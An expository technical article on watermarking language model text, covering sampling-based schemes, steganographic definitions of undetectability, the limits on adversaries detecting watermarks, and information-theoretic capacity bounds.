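# Theoretical limits on invisible and robust watermarks in language model text

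## How a signal can be hidden in sampled text

A watermark in language model text is a signal that the model's operator adds while the model generates the text, and that someone with a secret key can read afterwards. It is usually meant to show that an essay, a review or a news item came from a particular model.

One way to try to detect machine text without a watermark is to train a classifier on the habits of machine prose. Mantri and Wang (2026), in *Watermarking for Generative Models*, their notes on an MIT lecture, call these habits brittle markers because human writers share them and they fade as models write more like people. The operator could also keep a copy of every answer and check suspicious texts against the copies. In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, objected that these checks might reveal how other people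 had been using the model. A watermark avoids both problems, but only for models whose operators agree to add one.

### Tokens and sampling

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary, the full list of tokens, typically has 50,000 entries or more. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, the model computes a next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. A program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a special end token.

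*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) defines a language model as a deterministic algorithm that always gives the same distribution over the next token for the same prompt and preceding tokens. Randomness enters only when a token is sampled from that distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so two runs on the same prompt give the same answer.

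The program uses a string of random bits, called the seed, to draw tokens. Readers never see the seed, and the choice of seed doesn't affect the quality of the answer as long as each token comes up as often as the model's probabilities specify. So the operator can replace the random seed with one that only looks random and that the key-holder can recognise. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, written in late 2025, Aaronson recalled that people found it counterintuitive that his scheme leaves the model's probabilities as they are and changes only how the program uses them.

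Other ways of adding a signal have drawbacks. The operator could compute an authentication code from the finished text and append it, but anyone can delete it. The operator could also make some tokens likelier than the model made them, but this changes the distribution of the text. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, grant that some changes of this kind may be harmless, but worry that nobody can measure quality across every use of a model. Leaving the distribution unchanged makes that measurement unnecessary.

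A signal can be hidden only if the draw involves chance. A request for the first hundred prime numbers has one right answer, and any change to it is a visible mistake.

### Keys, detectors and their errors

A watermarking scheme consists of a procedure that generates a secret key, a marking algorithm that uses the key to generate answers, and a detector. Many schemes produce random-looking bits with a pseudorandom function, which is a keyed function. Without the key, no efficient program can distinguish its outputs from random ones.

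The detector takes a text and the key, but not the prompt, and outputs yes or no. A teacher checking a suspicious essay, for example, rarely knows what the student typed. Without the prompt, the detector cannot recompute the probabilities behind each token, so the watermark must be detectable from the text and the key alone. Christ and colleagues mention an earlier method for hiding messages in model output that assumed the reader had those probabilities, an assumption they consider unrealistic for watermarks.

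One of the two errors a detector can make is a false positive, where it outputs yes on text that did not come from the watermarked model. This could lead to a student being wrongly accused of cheating. Soundness requires that false positives almost never happen. In Mantri and Wang's version, for every fixed text, the probability over the choice of key that the detector outputs yes is at most 2^(−λ), where λ is a security parameter that the operator picks. At λ = 40, that is about one in a trillion. The definition therefore assumes nothing about how people write, except that they do so without knowing the key.

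No scheme can guarantee that it will catch every answer a model writes. A person and a model asked to list the prime numbers will produce the same list, so a detector that flags the model's list will also flag the person's. Christ and colleagues prioritise soundness, which means not flagging human text, and require detection only when enough randomness went into the text.

A watermark is of little use if a few edits make it undetectable. It is robust to a stated class of changes, such as replacing a tenth of the words at random or deleting every third sentence, if the detector still works after them. Calling a watermark "robust" without stating the class leaves out most of what a reader needs to know.

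A zero-bit watermark conveys only its presence, while a multi-bit watermark also carries a message, such as a user number. Watermarks also vary in how invisible they are. A distortion-free scheme preserves the model's distribution in any single answer. An undetectable scheme meets a stricter standard, because no efficient test can distinguish its output from the unwatermarked model's, however many answers the test collects.

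### Entropy

Entropy is the standard measure of how random a draw from a distribution is. It is the average of −log₂ of the outcome's probability, and it equals the average number of random bits that go into one draw. A fair coin has one bit of entropy and a fair eight-sided die has three.

Entropy describes all the answers a model might have given. For a particular answer, Christ and colleagues use the empirical entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to that text. If a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.99, the empirical entropy of that answer is about 0.014 bits, which leaves practically no room for a signal. If it is asked for the opening of a story and writes 100 tokens, each of which had probability 1/8 when it was drawn, the empirical entropy is 300 bits, which leaves plenty of room.

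Entropy and empirical entropy can differ greatly. For example, a model might respond to a prompt by refusing half the time, always in the same words, and otherwise writing one of 2^200 equally likely stories. The entropy is 101 bits, but the refusal has an empirical entropy of only one bit, and no detector could recognise it reliably without also flagging people who wrote the same sentence. Guarantees of detection therefore depend on the empirical entropy of the particular text, which the detector usually cannot compute because it doesn't have the prompt.

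Real answers have less entropy than one might guess. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured it as a "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. It compared base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families with the versions that Meta had tuned to follow instructions. Tuning cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer (from roughly 3.6 bits per token to about 0.26). The branching factor also tended to shrink as the text went on, so a final answer that comes after a long chain of reasoning has little entropy left. The tuning that makes a model useful also leaves less room to hide a watermark. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may have different figures.

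Entropy also depends on subject matter. *WaterMod* (2025), which tests watermarking on open text, school mathematics and programming, attributes the low entropy of code to its rigid syntax. After the opening of a standard loop, for example, there is often only one sensible way to continue.

### The seed-bit sampling rule

The mechanism is easiest to see with only two tokens, 0 and 1. It extends to any vocabulary, because a program can give each token its own string of bits, with no string the beginning of another, and choose the bits one at a time. For example, suppose the candidates are "the", "a" and "its", with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and codes 0, 10 and 11. The first bit should be 1 with probability 0.5. If it is, the second should be 1 with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Each word then keeps its original probability.

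Christ and Gunn note that translating tokens into binary keeps the empirical entropy of the whole text but spreads it over more symbols. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and codes of equal length, each token takes 17 bits, so one bit of entropy per token becomes about 0.06 bits per binary symbol. A code that gives common tokens shorter strings uses fewer symbols on average, which leaves more entropy per symbol.

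Let p be the probability that the model wants for a 1, and let x be the next bit of the seed, itself 0 or 1 with equal probability. Christ and Gunn's rule is:

- if p is at most 1/2, emit 1 with probability 2xp;
- if p is greater than 1/2, emit 1 with probability 1 − 2(1 − x)(1 − p).

Suppose p = 0.1. If the seed bit x is 0, then 2xp = 0 and the program always emits 0. If x is 1, it emits 1 with probability 0.2. Each case occurs half the time, so the overall probability of a 1 is 0.1, the same as the model's. Without the seed, the output follows the model's distribution exactly, but someone who can see the seed finds that the token tends to match the seed bit.

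| p | Chance of a 1 if the seed bit is 0 | Chance of a 1 if the seed bit is 1 | Average | Token and seed bit disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

The probability of disagreement in the last column is |p − 1/2|. When p is at most 1/2, the token always matches a seed bit of 0 and differs from a seed bit of 1 with probability 1 − 2p. Since each seed value occurs half the time, the token and seed bit disagree with probability (1 − 2p)/2 = 1/2 − p. The same reasoning for p above 1/2 gives p − 1/2. At p = 1/2 the token always matches the seed bit. At p = 0 or p = 1 they disagree half the time, as two unrelated fair coins would, so the token gives the detector no information.

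The text is therefore a noisy copy of the seed, and the noise is greatest where the model is most certain. A detector that has the seed does not need the prompt, because it can compare the seed with the text symbol by symbol and count the matches.

Suppose a text has 1,000 binary symbols, all with p = 0.1. The expected number of matches is 600. Text written independently of the seed would match about 500 times, with a standard deviation of 16, so the watermarked text is expected to score more than six standard deviations higher. With p = 0.01 the expected number is only 510, which is well within chance variation, and the detector would need about 100 times as much text for the same confidence. The entropy of each draw is only about six times lower in the second case, so the signal shrinks much faster than the entropy, at least for this rule and a plain count of matches.

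The operator still needs a way to choose the seed. If the operator reuses one stored seed for every answer, each single answer has the right distribution, but the first token of every answer is biased in the same direction, as is the second, and a user who asks often enough will notice. A fresh random seed for each answer removes this pattern, but then the detector has nothing to compare the text against. Christ and Gunn solve this with a pseudorandom code, an error-correcting code whose codewords look random to anyone without the key. The earliest schemes used a simpler method, computing the random-looking values from the preceding words.

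### The first schemes, 2022 and 2023

Aaronson worked out his scheme during a leave at OpenAI, where the engineer Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype. A keyed pseudorandom function uses the last few tokens to assign each candidate token v a number R_v between 0 and 1. The program then emits the token with the largest R_v^(1/p_v), where p_v is the probability of v. Raising a number below 1 to a high power shrinks it, so an unlikely token wins only if its R_v is very close to 1. *TextSeal* (2026) restates the proof that each token v is chosen with probability p_v. The value −ln(R_v)/p_v follows an exponential distribution with rate p_v, and the winning token is the one with the smallest such value. Among independent exponential variables, the chance of being smallest is proportional to the rate. The method is usually called Gumbel-max, after an equivalent trick in statistics.

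To detect the mark, the key-holder recomputes R for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − R). *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) describes this score as a baseline in many later studies. In unmarked text, R is uniform and each term averages 1. In marked text, the chosen tokens tend to have larger R. The average is 0.91 for a token that had probability 0.1, but 0.5, the same as in unmarked text, for a token that was certain. Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed to give a reasonable signal. The same few preceding tokens always yield the same numbers, so the mark stays hidden only while answers do not share long enough stretches of text.

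*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that changes the token probabilities instead. It uses the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, then raises the scores of the green tokens before sampling the next one. The detector counts green tokens. If the lists are equal in size, ordinary text should be about half green, and a threshold four standard deviations above that gives a false-positive probability of about 3 in 100,000. In a test on 200-token texts from the model OPT-1.3B, the detector caught 98.4% of the watermarked texts, and most of those it missed had low entropy.

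The boost changes what the model writes. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the boost is the one from that test, which multiplies the odds of a green word against a red one by about 7.4. If the likelier word is red and the other is green, the likelier word's probability falls to 0.55. Its average over all the ways of colouring the two words is about 0.83, so the distortion remains when averaged over many keys, whereas under the seed-bit rule it averages out.

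Neither scheme was built to withstand thorough rewriting. Aaronson expected his signal to survive a few insertions and deletions or some reshuffled sentences, but said that a paraphrase by another AI model would defeat it. Two questions remain. The first is how much signal sampled text can carry without changing its distribution, measured either in message bits per token or in the number of tokens a yes-or-no detector needs. The second is whether a single watermark can be invisible to everyone without the key and still survive rewriting. Christ and Gunn explain why this looks doubtful from the start. Preserving quality means altering the text as little as possible, but robustness seems to require altering it a great deal.

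## Definitions of invisibility, from steganography to language models

The formal definitions of an invisible watermark come from steganography, the study of hiding messages in communication that looks innocent. The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed its standard problem in 1983. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and will punish them if one appears to contain a hidden message. The warden knows their method but not the secret key they share. In watermarking, the model's operator corresponds to Alice, the detector to Bob, and the warden to anyone who studies the model's answers without the key.

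### Cachin's bound on the warden's errors

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, first presented in 1998, treats the warden's task as a statistical test. The warden sees a text and must decide whether it came from P_C, the distribution of innocent texts, or from P_S, the distribution of texts with something hidden in them. Cachin measures the gap between the two by their KL divergence:

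D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂(P_C(x)/P_S(x)), summed over all texts x.

The divergence is the average evidence, in bits, that an innocent text provides of its innocence. It is zero only if the distributions are identical. A system is ε-secure if the divergence is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

A limit on every possible test follows in two steps. A test boils a text down to one of two verdicts, and no processing of data can increase the KL divergence. So the divergence between the verdicts on innocent text and the verdicts on marked text is also at most ε. Let α be the probability of a false alarm and β the probability of missing a marked text. Then

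α log₂(α/(1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂((1 − α)/β) ≤ ε.

If the warden never raises a false alarm, α is 0 and the inequality shrinks to log₂(1/β) ≤ ε, or β ≥ 2^(−ε).

Suppose a watermark introduces a divergence of ε = 0.001 bits per answer. Since 2^(−0.001) is about 0.9993, a test with no false alarms must miss more than 99.9% of marked answers when it sees them one at a time. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) applies a standard inequality to language model text that limits the difference between the distributions of marked and unmarked answers to √(ε ln 2/2), or 0.019 in this case. Even if the warden tolerates false alarms, the rate at which it catches marked answers can therefore be at most 1.9 percentage points higher than the rate at which it wrongly flags unmarked ones.

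A watermark that nobody could find in one answer can be fairly easy to find in a large archive, because divergences add up over independent answers. Ten thousand answers at 0.001 bits each make 10 bits, which reduces the lower bound on the miss rate from 99.9% to 2^(−10), or about one collection in a thousand. A real test may do worse than this bound. But if the evidence is spread thinly and evenly over the answers, the total is roughly normally distributed, and the best test can keep false alarms and misses down to about 3% each.

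Evidence of a watermark also adds up across the tokens within an answer. If a 500-token answer is to give only 0.001 bits in total, each token can add only two millionths of a bit on average. The green-list scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues adds far more. In the earlier two-word example, the boost lowered the likelier word's average probability from 0.9 to 0.83, which adds about 0.026 bits. About 40 such choices, each with a fresh colouring, therefore give a full bit of evidence to someone who doesn't know the colours.

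Cachin warned that the definition depends on an accurate description of innocent text. If prisoners normally exchanged random bits, an encrypted message would be perfectly secure, but no warden would let such letters through. This is mostly not a problem for watermarks, because the text to imitate is the model's own output, and the operator can compute its probabilities exactly. A more important limitation is that Cachin's definition averages over outside circumstances that everyone knows, such as the weather. A prompt is such a circumstance, but users choose their prompts, and a hostile user will choose the ones that best expose the watermark.

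### A warden with limited computing time

Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, replaced the distance between distributions with a game against an efficient program, partly because information-theoretic treatments need arbitrarily long shared secrets. In the journal version (2009), they make this objection and add that those treatments model ordinary communication too simply. They point out that computer traffic, for example, carries sequence numbers, and a warden who saw only odd ones would become suspicious. Their definition therefore starts from a probability distribution over sequences of documents, in which each document can depend on the ones before it.

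The game is called a chosen hiddentext attack. The warden W gets access to a source that is one of two things. It either hides messages under a random key, or ignores the messages and draws innocent documents of the same total length. W chooses the messages and the history that precedes them, makes as many requests as its time allows, and finally outputs a guess. Its advantage is

|Pr[W outputs 1 when the source hides messages] − Pr[W outputs 1 when the source is innocent]|.

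The system is secure if this advantage is tiny for every warden within a given budget of time and requests.

Their simplest scheme meets the definition even though Alice can only draw samples. To send one bit, she draws a document and applies a keyed function that outputs 0 or 1. She sends the document if the output matches her bit, and otherwise draws a second document and sends it without checking. The function's outputs look like coin flips to anyone without the key, so the warden always sees an ordinary draw. Bob, who has the key, recovers the correct bit about three times in four if documents rarely repeat, so Alice repeats the bit in enough documents for him to take a majority vote. The argument fails if the function ever receives the same input twice, so Alice and Bob also keep a shared counter.

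Hopper and colleagues prove that a scheme which must work for any source, and which draws t samples to encode a block, can hide only about log₂ t bits in it, so hiding twenty bits in a block takes about a million samples. They also prove that, for someone who can draw samples, secure steganography is possible if and only if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most cryptographers believe they exist, although nobody has proved it.

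### Undetectability under chosen prompts

Christ and colleagues carried this definition over to language models in 2023. Let Model be the function that returns next-token probabilities, let Answer be ordinary sampling from it, and let Wat_k be the watermarked version under a random key k. A watermark is undetectable if, for every program D that runs in time polynomial in the security parameter λ,

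|Pr[D(Model, Answer) = 1] − Pr[D(Model, Wat_k) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ).

Here negl(λ) stands for a quantity that, for every constant c, falls below 1/λ^c once λ is large enough. D may send any prompts and choose each one based on the earlier answers. It can also look up the unwatermarked model's exact probabilities for any text, so the guarantee holds even against someone who has a copy of that model.

The formula closely resembles the one from 2002, but the encoder has different information. Hopper and colleagues gave their encoder only samples, so they had to assume that the communication always contains some uncertainty. A chatbot's operator can't assume that, because some requests, such as one for the first hundred primes, leave almost no uncertainty in the answer. But the operator sees the full distribution at every step, so the marking algorithm of Christ and colleagues can keep a running total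 of the answer's empirical entropy and leave the text alone until the total is high enough. It then feeds the text already written into a keyed function, which supplies pseudorandom numbers for choosing the tokens that follow. If the total never gets high enough, the answer contains no watermark to detect.

A watermark detector has only the text and the key, which is less than Bob has. Bob knows the history of the conversation in the scheme from 2002, and the receiver in Yan and Murawaki's system has the model, the prompt and the key, so it can recompute every probability the sender used. This lets their method turn nearly 100% of the entropy into message bits. In Cachin's model, Bob even knows in advance whether Alice is hiding anything, which a watermark detector has to find out. Soundness, which the steganographic definitions don't include, therefore becomes a separate requirement.

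### Perfection in a single answer

Between a small divergence and undetectability lies distortion-freeness. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, define it for a rule Γ that takes a random number ξ from the key and a next-token distribution μ and returns a token. The rule is distortion-free if, for every μ and every token y,

Pr[Γ(ξ, μ) = y] = μ(y),

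where the probability is over the choice of ξ. If each token of an answer uses a fresh ξ, the whole answer then has exactly the model's distribution. The equality is exact and holds against an observer with any amount of computing power. But it covers one answer, averaged over keys.

Rounding can break perfect security by a very small amount. In an example from Yan and Murawaki, a token should have probability 0.65, but a 16-bit message can take only 65,536 values, so the token's probability is rounded to 42,599/65,536, about nine millionths too high. By Cachin's measure, it would take almost four billion such draws to build up one bit of evidence. The rounding error grows as later tokens narrow the range of possible messages, which is one reason Yan and Murawaki redesigned the method to have zero divergence at every step.

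A coupling of two random variables is a joint distribution that preserves each variable's own distribution. An encoder turns random-looking bits into text, and it is perfectly secure exactly when that text has the same distribution as innocent text. Every perfectly secure encoder is therefore a coupling of the input bits with innocent text, and every such coupling gives a perfectly secure encoder. Couplings differ in how much the text reveals about the bits. If the two are independent, the text carries no information about the bits. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates the theorem that a perfectly secure encoder conveys the most information exactly when it comes from a minimum-entropy coupling, meaning one whose joint distribution has the least entropy.

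The seed-bit rule is a small case of this. Suppose we have a fair seed bit and a binary symbol that should be 1 with probability 0.1. Couplings of the two differ only in how they divide the 0.1 between the two values of the seed bit, and the joint entropy is lowest when all of it goes to one value, as it does under the rule. The symbol has an entropy of 0.47 bits, but it then carries about 0.11 bits of information about the seed, which is the most that any perfectly secure coupling of this one bit and this one symbol can achieve.

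Finding good couplings for a whole vocabulary can take a lot of computation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) lists the coupling-based method iMEC among four methods that preserve the model's distribution exactly. The computation iMEC needs per token grows exponentially with the number of message bits it handles in a block.

### What a collection of answers gives away

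Suppose the operator uses one random seed as the key for every answer, and the model is equally likely to open its answer to some prompt with a 0 or a 1. Under the seed-bit rule, the first symbol equals the first seed bit, so if that bit is 1, every answer to the prompt opens with a 1. A user can't detect the watermark from one answer, because half of all possible keys would have produced a 0, but asking 20 times gives 20 answers that open with the same symbol, which the original model would produce about twice in a million attempts.

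Answers that share a seed are not independent, so their divergences no longer add up. Cachin's divergence here is zero for one answer but infinite for two, because the original model starts two answers differently half the time and the marked model never does.

The generating procedure of Kuditipudi and colleagues is deterministic, so with a fixed starting point it would return the same text to the same prompt every time. They therefore store a long sequence of random numbers and start each answer at a random place in it. Still, a sequence with 10,000 starting places allows at most 10,000 different answers to any one prompt. After about 120 requests with that prompt, the chance that two answers match word for word is already one half. A longer sequence makes repeats rarer, but it slows detection in proportion because the detector has to search all of it. Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks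 for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, criticize a recent distortion-free scheme that withstands edits for the same two problems, too little variety and slow detection.

Storing more seeds doesn't solve the problem. Christ and Gunn consider an operator who keeps a family of seeds and picks one at random for each answer. The detector must try every seed, so it can be efficient only if the number of seeds is moderate. An efficient adversary can then collect enough answers for seeds to recur. With a million seeds, about 1,200 answers give an even chance that two share a seed. Christ and Gunn conclude that every efficient scheme of this type has an efficient adversary who can recognise it without the key.

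Reuse can bias even a single answer. The schemes of Aaronson and of Kirchenbauer and colleagues reuse their random-looking values whenever the same few tokens recur, which can happen often in a long answer. Kuditipudi and colleagues saw noticeable bias from this when they asked models for a list of 20 movies, where similar contexts keep recurring, so they don't count either scheme as distortion-free. Computing the values from more tokens makes repeats rarer, but then changing any one of those tokens destroys the signal in the next token.

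### Why the warden's computing time must be limited

Christ and colleagues give a short proof that no sound watermark with a fixed-length key can be invisible to an adversary with unlimited computing time. Suppose that the key has K bits and that, for some prompt, the detector flags at least a fraction ε of the watermarked answers. For each possible key k, let W_k be the set of texts the detector would flag under k. Soundness implies that the original model's answers rarely fall into W_k for a typical key. Watermarked answers fall into W_k much more often when k is the key in use.

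The adversary doesn't know which key is in use, but can try them all. It collects one batch of answers from the original model and one from the suspect source, and for each of the 2^K keys it counts how many answers in each batch lie in W_k. If the suspect source is the original model, the two counts are close for every key. If it is watermarked, the counts will usually differ noticeably for the true key.

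The chance that a key's count strays far from its true value falls exponentially with the size of the batch. A batch size proportional to K is therefore enough to keep all 2^K counts accurate together, so that no key stands out by luck. Christ and colleagues put the total at 20K/ε² requests. For a 128-bit key and a prompt whose answers the detector always flags, that is 2,560 requests, a modest number for a determined user. Searching through the keys, however, would take around ten trillion years at a billion billion keys per second.

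A few thousand answers therefore contain enough evidence to reveal the watermark, which stays hidden only because extracting that evidence takes too much computation. The only way to avoid relying on this difficulty is to use a key that grows with use. If the key is a long list of random numbers and the operator uses each number once, the answers have exactly the original distribution until the list runs out. An operator who wants to serve unlimited answers under one short key has to rely on a computational assumption. Christ and colleagues assume that one-way functions exist.

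Even an adversary with limited computing time can detect a watermark that often marks predictable answers. At most 2^t texts can have an empirical entropy of t bits or less, since each has a probability of at least 2^(−t). For t = 10, that is about a thousand texts, so an adversary can make enough requests to compare how often each one appears. Christ and colleagues prove that if a sound scheme marks a noticeable share of such answers, an adversary can detect it with a number of requests exponential in t. An undetectable watermark must therefore leave nearly all short and predictable answers unmarked.

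### Does provenance need undetectability?

Alice and Bob's steganography fails if anyone discovers that they are exchanging hidden messages. It is much less clear that an operator who wants to label machine text needs the same secrecy. Cachin treated watermarking as a different class of problem, in which everyone knows that a mark exists and the danger is that someone removes it. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) makes the same distinction, requiring steganography to hide the existence of a message and a watermark to survive edits.

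The main argument for undetectability, made by Christ and Gunn, is that it preserves quality. If an efficient program scored answers and gave the watermarked model lower scores on average, it could be used to distinguish the two models, which undetectability rules out. The guarantee also covers properties of many answers together, which distortion-freeness does not. For example, someone who asks for a product name in 50 separate conversations wants 50 independent ideas, but a reused seed would bias them all in the same direction.

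There are two further arguments for undetectability. Wang and Shang argue that it makes forgery harder, since outsiders have more trouble imitating a watermark they can't find. This protection is limited, because a forger can still edit genuine marked text. Undetectable schemes are also useful for building larger ones. Cohen and colleagues turn a watermark that only shows whether text is marked into one that identifies the user. They give each position in a binary user number one key for 0 and another for 1, then mark the text under the keys that match the user's number. Most of their guarantees require the underlying watermark to be undetectable. They can do without this property, but the resulting scheme is less robust.

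Undetectability also has drawbacks, including unmarked answers and a dependence on unproved assumptions. Kuditipudi and colleagues add fragility to the list. To avoid using the same input twice, the 2023 scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir computes its random-looking numbers from long blocks of text, and changing any token in a block breaks the mark in the next one. Kuditipudi and colleagues preferred a watermark that tolerates heavy editing, even though its text matches the model's distribution exactly only for a single answer and approximately over many. Christ and Gunn later tried to show, with pseudorandom codes, that an undetectable scheme doesn't have to be so fragile.

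Watermarking for provenance seems to require less than undetectability but more than distortion-freeness for a single answer. Answers should stay as good and as varied as they would be without the watermark, however many a user requests. Wang and Shang in effect treat this as a goal of its own, with a practical scheme that allows exponentially many different answers and a separate, theoretical scheme that is provably undetectable. Undetectability has a precise definition, so designers can prove that a scheme meets it, but there is no agreed test for whether answers stay as good.

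A watermark can also lose its secrecy without lowering the quality of the text, if the operator publishes the key. Christ and colleagues point out that anyone could then run the detector, so the watermark would no longer be undetectable. The answers would still be as good as before for every purpose unrelated to the key. But the operator would lose protection against people who want to remove or forge the mark, since they could check each attempt against the detector.

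## Capacity theorems: how many message bits a token can carry

A multi-bit watermark could carry a 64-bit identifier, enough to give every answer its own number. Whether the identifier fits depends on the text's capacity, the highest number of message bits per token that a decoder can recover with an error probability that approaches zero as the text gets longer.

Capacity formulas use mutual information, I(A;B), which is the average number of bits that B reveals about A. It equals the entropy of A minus the entropy A still has once B is known. It is zero if A and B are independent, and it equals the entropy of A if B determines A.

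### The information-hiding game

Moulin and O'Sullivan (2000), in *Information-theoretic analysis of information hiding*, treated watermarking as a game between an embedder and an attacker. Their theory suits works that exist before anyone marks them, such as photographs. The embedder changes an original S into a marked copy X, the attacker changes X into Y, and the decoder tries to read the message from Y with the help of a key K. A numerical measure of distortion limits how much each player may change. The capacity is

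C = max min [I(U;Y|K) − I(U;S|K)],

where the maximum runs over the embedder's permitted methods and the minimum over the attacker's permitted changes. U is the codeword that represents the message, and both terms are conditional on the key. I(U;Y|K) measures how much of the codeword gets through to the decoder. I(U;S|K) is the price of choosing a codeword that suits the original. The minimum sits inside the maximum because the attacker responds to the embedder's method with the most damaging change allowed. The decoder also knows which attack it faces, which is a generous assumption.

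The squared difference between the original and altered pixels can measure distortion in a photograph. Text has no comparable measure, since replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and rewriting every word can preserve it.

O'Sullivan and Moulin (2003), in the journal version of *Information-theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding*, found that for Gaussian signals and for small distortions, the capacity is the same whether or not the decoder has the original signal. For language models, having the original matters much more.

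Wang and Moulin (2007), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, added the condition that X must have exactly the same distribution as S. This restricts the embedder, so it cannot raise the capacity. If nobody attacks and X may differ from S by any amount, the embedder can ignore S and write a new text from the same distribution. Then U, X and Y are all the same text, I(U;S) is zero, and the capacity is still the full entropy of the text. But this calculation assumes that the decoder knows the distribution of innocent texts. A watermark detector usually doesn't, because that distribution depends on the prompt.

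### Side information that only the encoder has

Gelfand and Pinsker solved a general problem of this kind in 1980, and the subtracted term in the hiding formula comes from their theorem. The usual illustration is a faulty memory chip. Suppose it has 1,000 cells, half of which are stuck, some at 0 and some at 1. The program that writes to the chip has a list of the stuck cells, but the program that reads it does not.

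If both programs knew which cells were stuck, they could skip them and store 500 bits. The theorem implies that nearly 500 bits fit even if only the writer knows. The two programs agree in advance on a bin of slightly more than 2^500 random patterns for each message. A random pattern agrees with all 500 stuck cells with probability 2^(−500), so the message's bin very probably contains a pattern that fits. The writer stores that pattern, and the reader looks up which bin it belongs to. The 2^1000 possible patterns can fill nearly 2^500 bins. In the formula, I(U;Y) is one bit per cell and I(U;S) is half a bit.

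This works only if the writer sees all the faults before it chooses a pattern. If it discovers each fault on reaching the cell, it can only write an ordinary codeword, and a stuck cell will hold the wrong bit half the time. A quarter of the cells are then wrong, and the capacity falls to about 0.19 bits per cell, or 189 bits for the chip.

The operator of an ordinary language model learns the next-token distributions one at a time, because each depends on the tokens already chosen. Looking further ahead would mean running the model on every possible continuation.

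### The capacity of distortion-free text

Gilani, Vithana and colleagues (2026), in *ARCMARK*, derived the capacity for this situation. The encoder sees each next-token distribution Q only when it arises, the decoder never sees it, and the two share fresh random side information at every step. If the distributions at different steps are independent draws from one population, the capacity is

R = max I(W;X), subject to Pr(X = x | Q = q) = q(x).

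W is a symbol that combines the message with the shared randomness, and X is the token. The maximum is over the distribution of W and the rules for choosing a token from W and Q. The condition after "subject to" requires the watermark to be distortion-free. The formula has no subtracted term because W does not depend on Q. The theorem assumes no editing, so the decoder receives every token as the model wrote it.

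How many message bits a token can carry depends on what the decoder knows. Suppose the model chooses between 0 and 1, and chooses 1 with probability p = 0.1. The entropy of this choice is 0.469 bits. If the encoder and decoder both know p, they can use all 0.469 bits for the message. The encoder takes a shared random number between 0 and 1, shifts it by an amount that depends on the message, and emits a 1 if the result is below p. A decoder that knew the shifted number and p could predict the symbol exactly.

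The seed-bit rule conveys less. The seed bit is 1 half the time, and the symbol then still has 0.722 bits of entropy, which averages to 0.361 bits over both seed values. A decoder given p therefore gets only 0.469 − 0.361 = 0.108 bits of information about the seed.

Suppose p is 0.1 at half the positions and 0.9 at the other half, and the decoder can't tell which is which. It knows only that the symbol and seed bit agree 60% of the time, which provides 0.029 bits of information.

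Much of this last loss comes from the rule. If the rule uses a finely divided random number instead of a single seed bit, a value below 0.1 produces a 1 at either kind of position, and a value above 0.9 produces a 0. For values in between, the symbol depends only on p, so it gives this decoder no information. One position in five therefore carries a full bit, for an average of 0.2 bits per position. The formula of Gilani and colleagues implies that no distortion-free rule can do better here.

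| Rule and decoder | Bits per choice | Bits in 500 choices | Choices needed for 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine random number, decoder knows p | 0.469 | 234 | 137 |
| Fine random number, decoder can't tell 0.1 from 0.9 | 0.2 | 100 | 320 |
| Seed bit, decoder knows p | 0.108 | 54 | 593 |
| Seed bit, decoder can't tell 0.1 from 0.9 | 0.029 | 15 | about 2,200 |

With 500 choices, a 64-bit identifier fits easily if the decoder knows p. If the decoder doesn't know p, the identifier still fits under the best rule, but the seed-bit rule can carry fewer than 16 of its bits. These limits are for long texts, and a real code has to stay somewhat below them.

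Editing reduces the figures further. Suppose someone replaces a tenth of the symbols with coin flips, and the decoder can still line up the rest with the shared randomness. When the decoder can't tell 0.1 from 0.9, the best rule drops from 100 bits to about 71, and the seed-bit rule from 15 to about 12. Inserting or deleting symbols does more damage because it shifts everything that follows.

### ArcMark

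Applying the capacity formula to a real model would require knowing how its next-token distributions vary across prompts and positions. Gilani and colleagues solved a simplified case, in which each token is chosen with equal probability from two candidates drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. The entropy is one bit per token, but for a large vocabulary the capacity is only 1 − 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.279 bits per token, because the decoder receives the chosen token but not the alternative.

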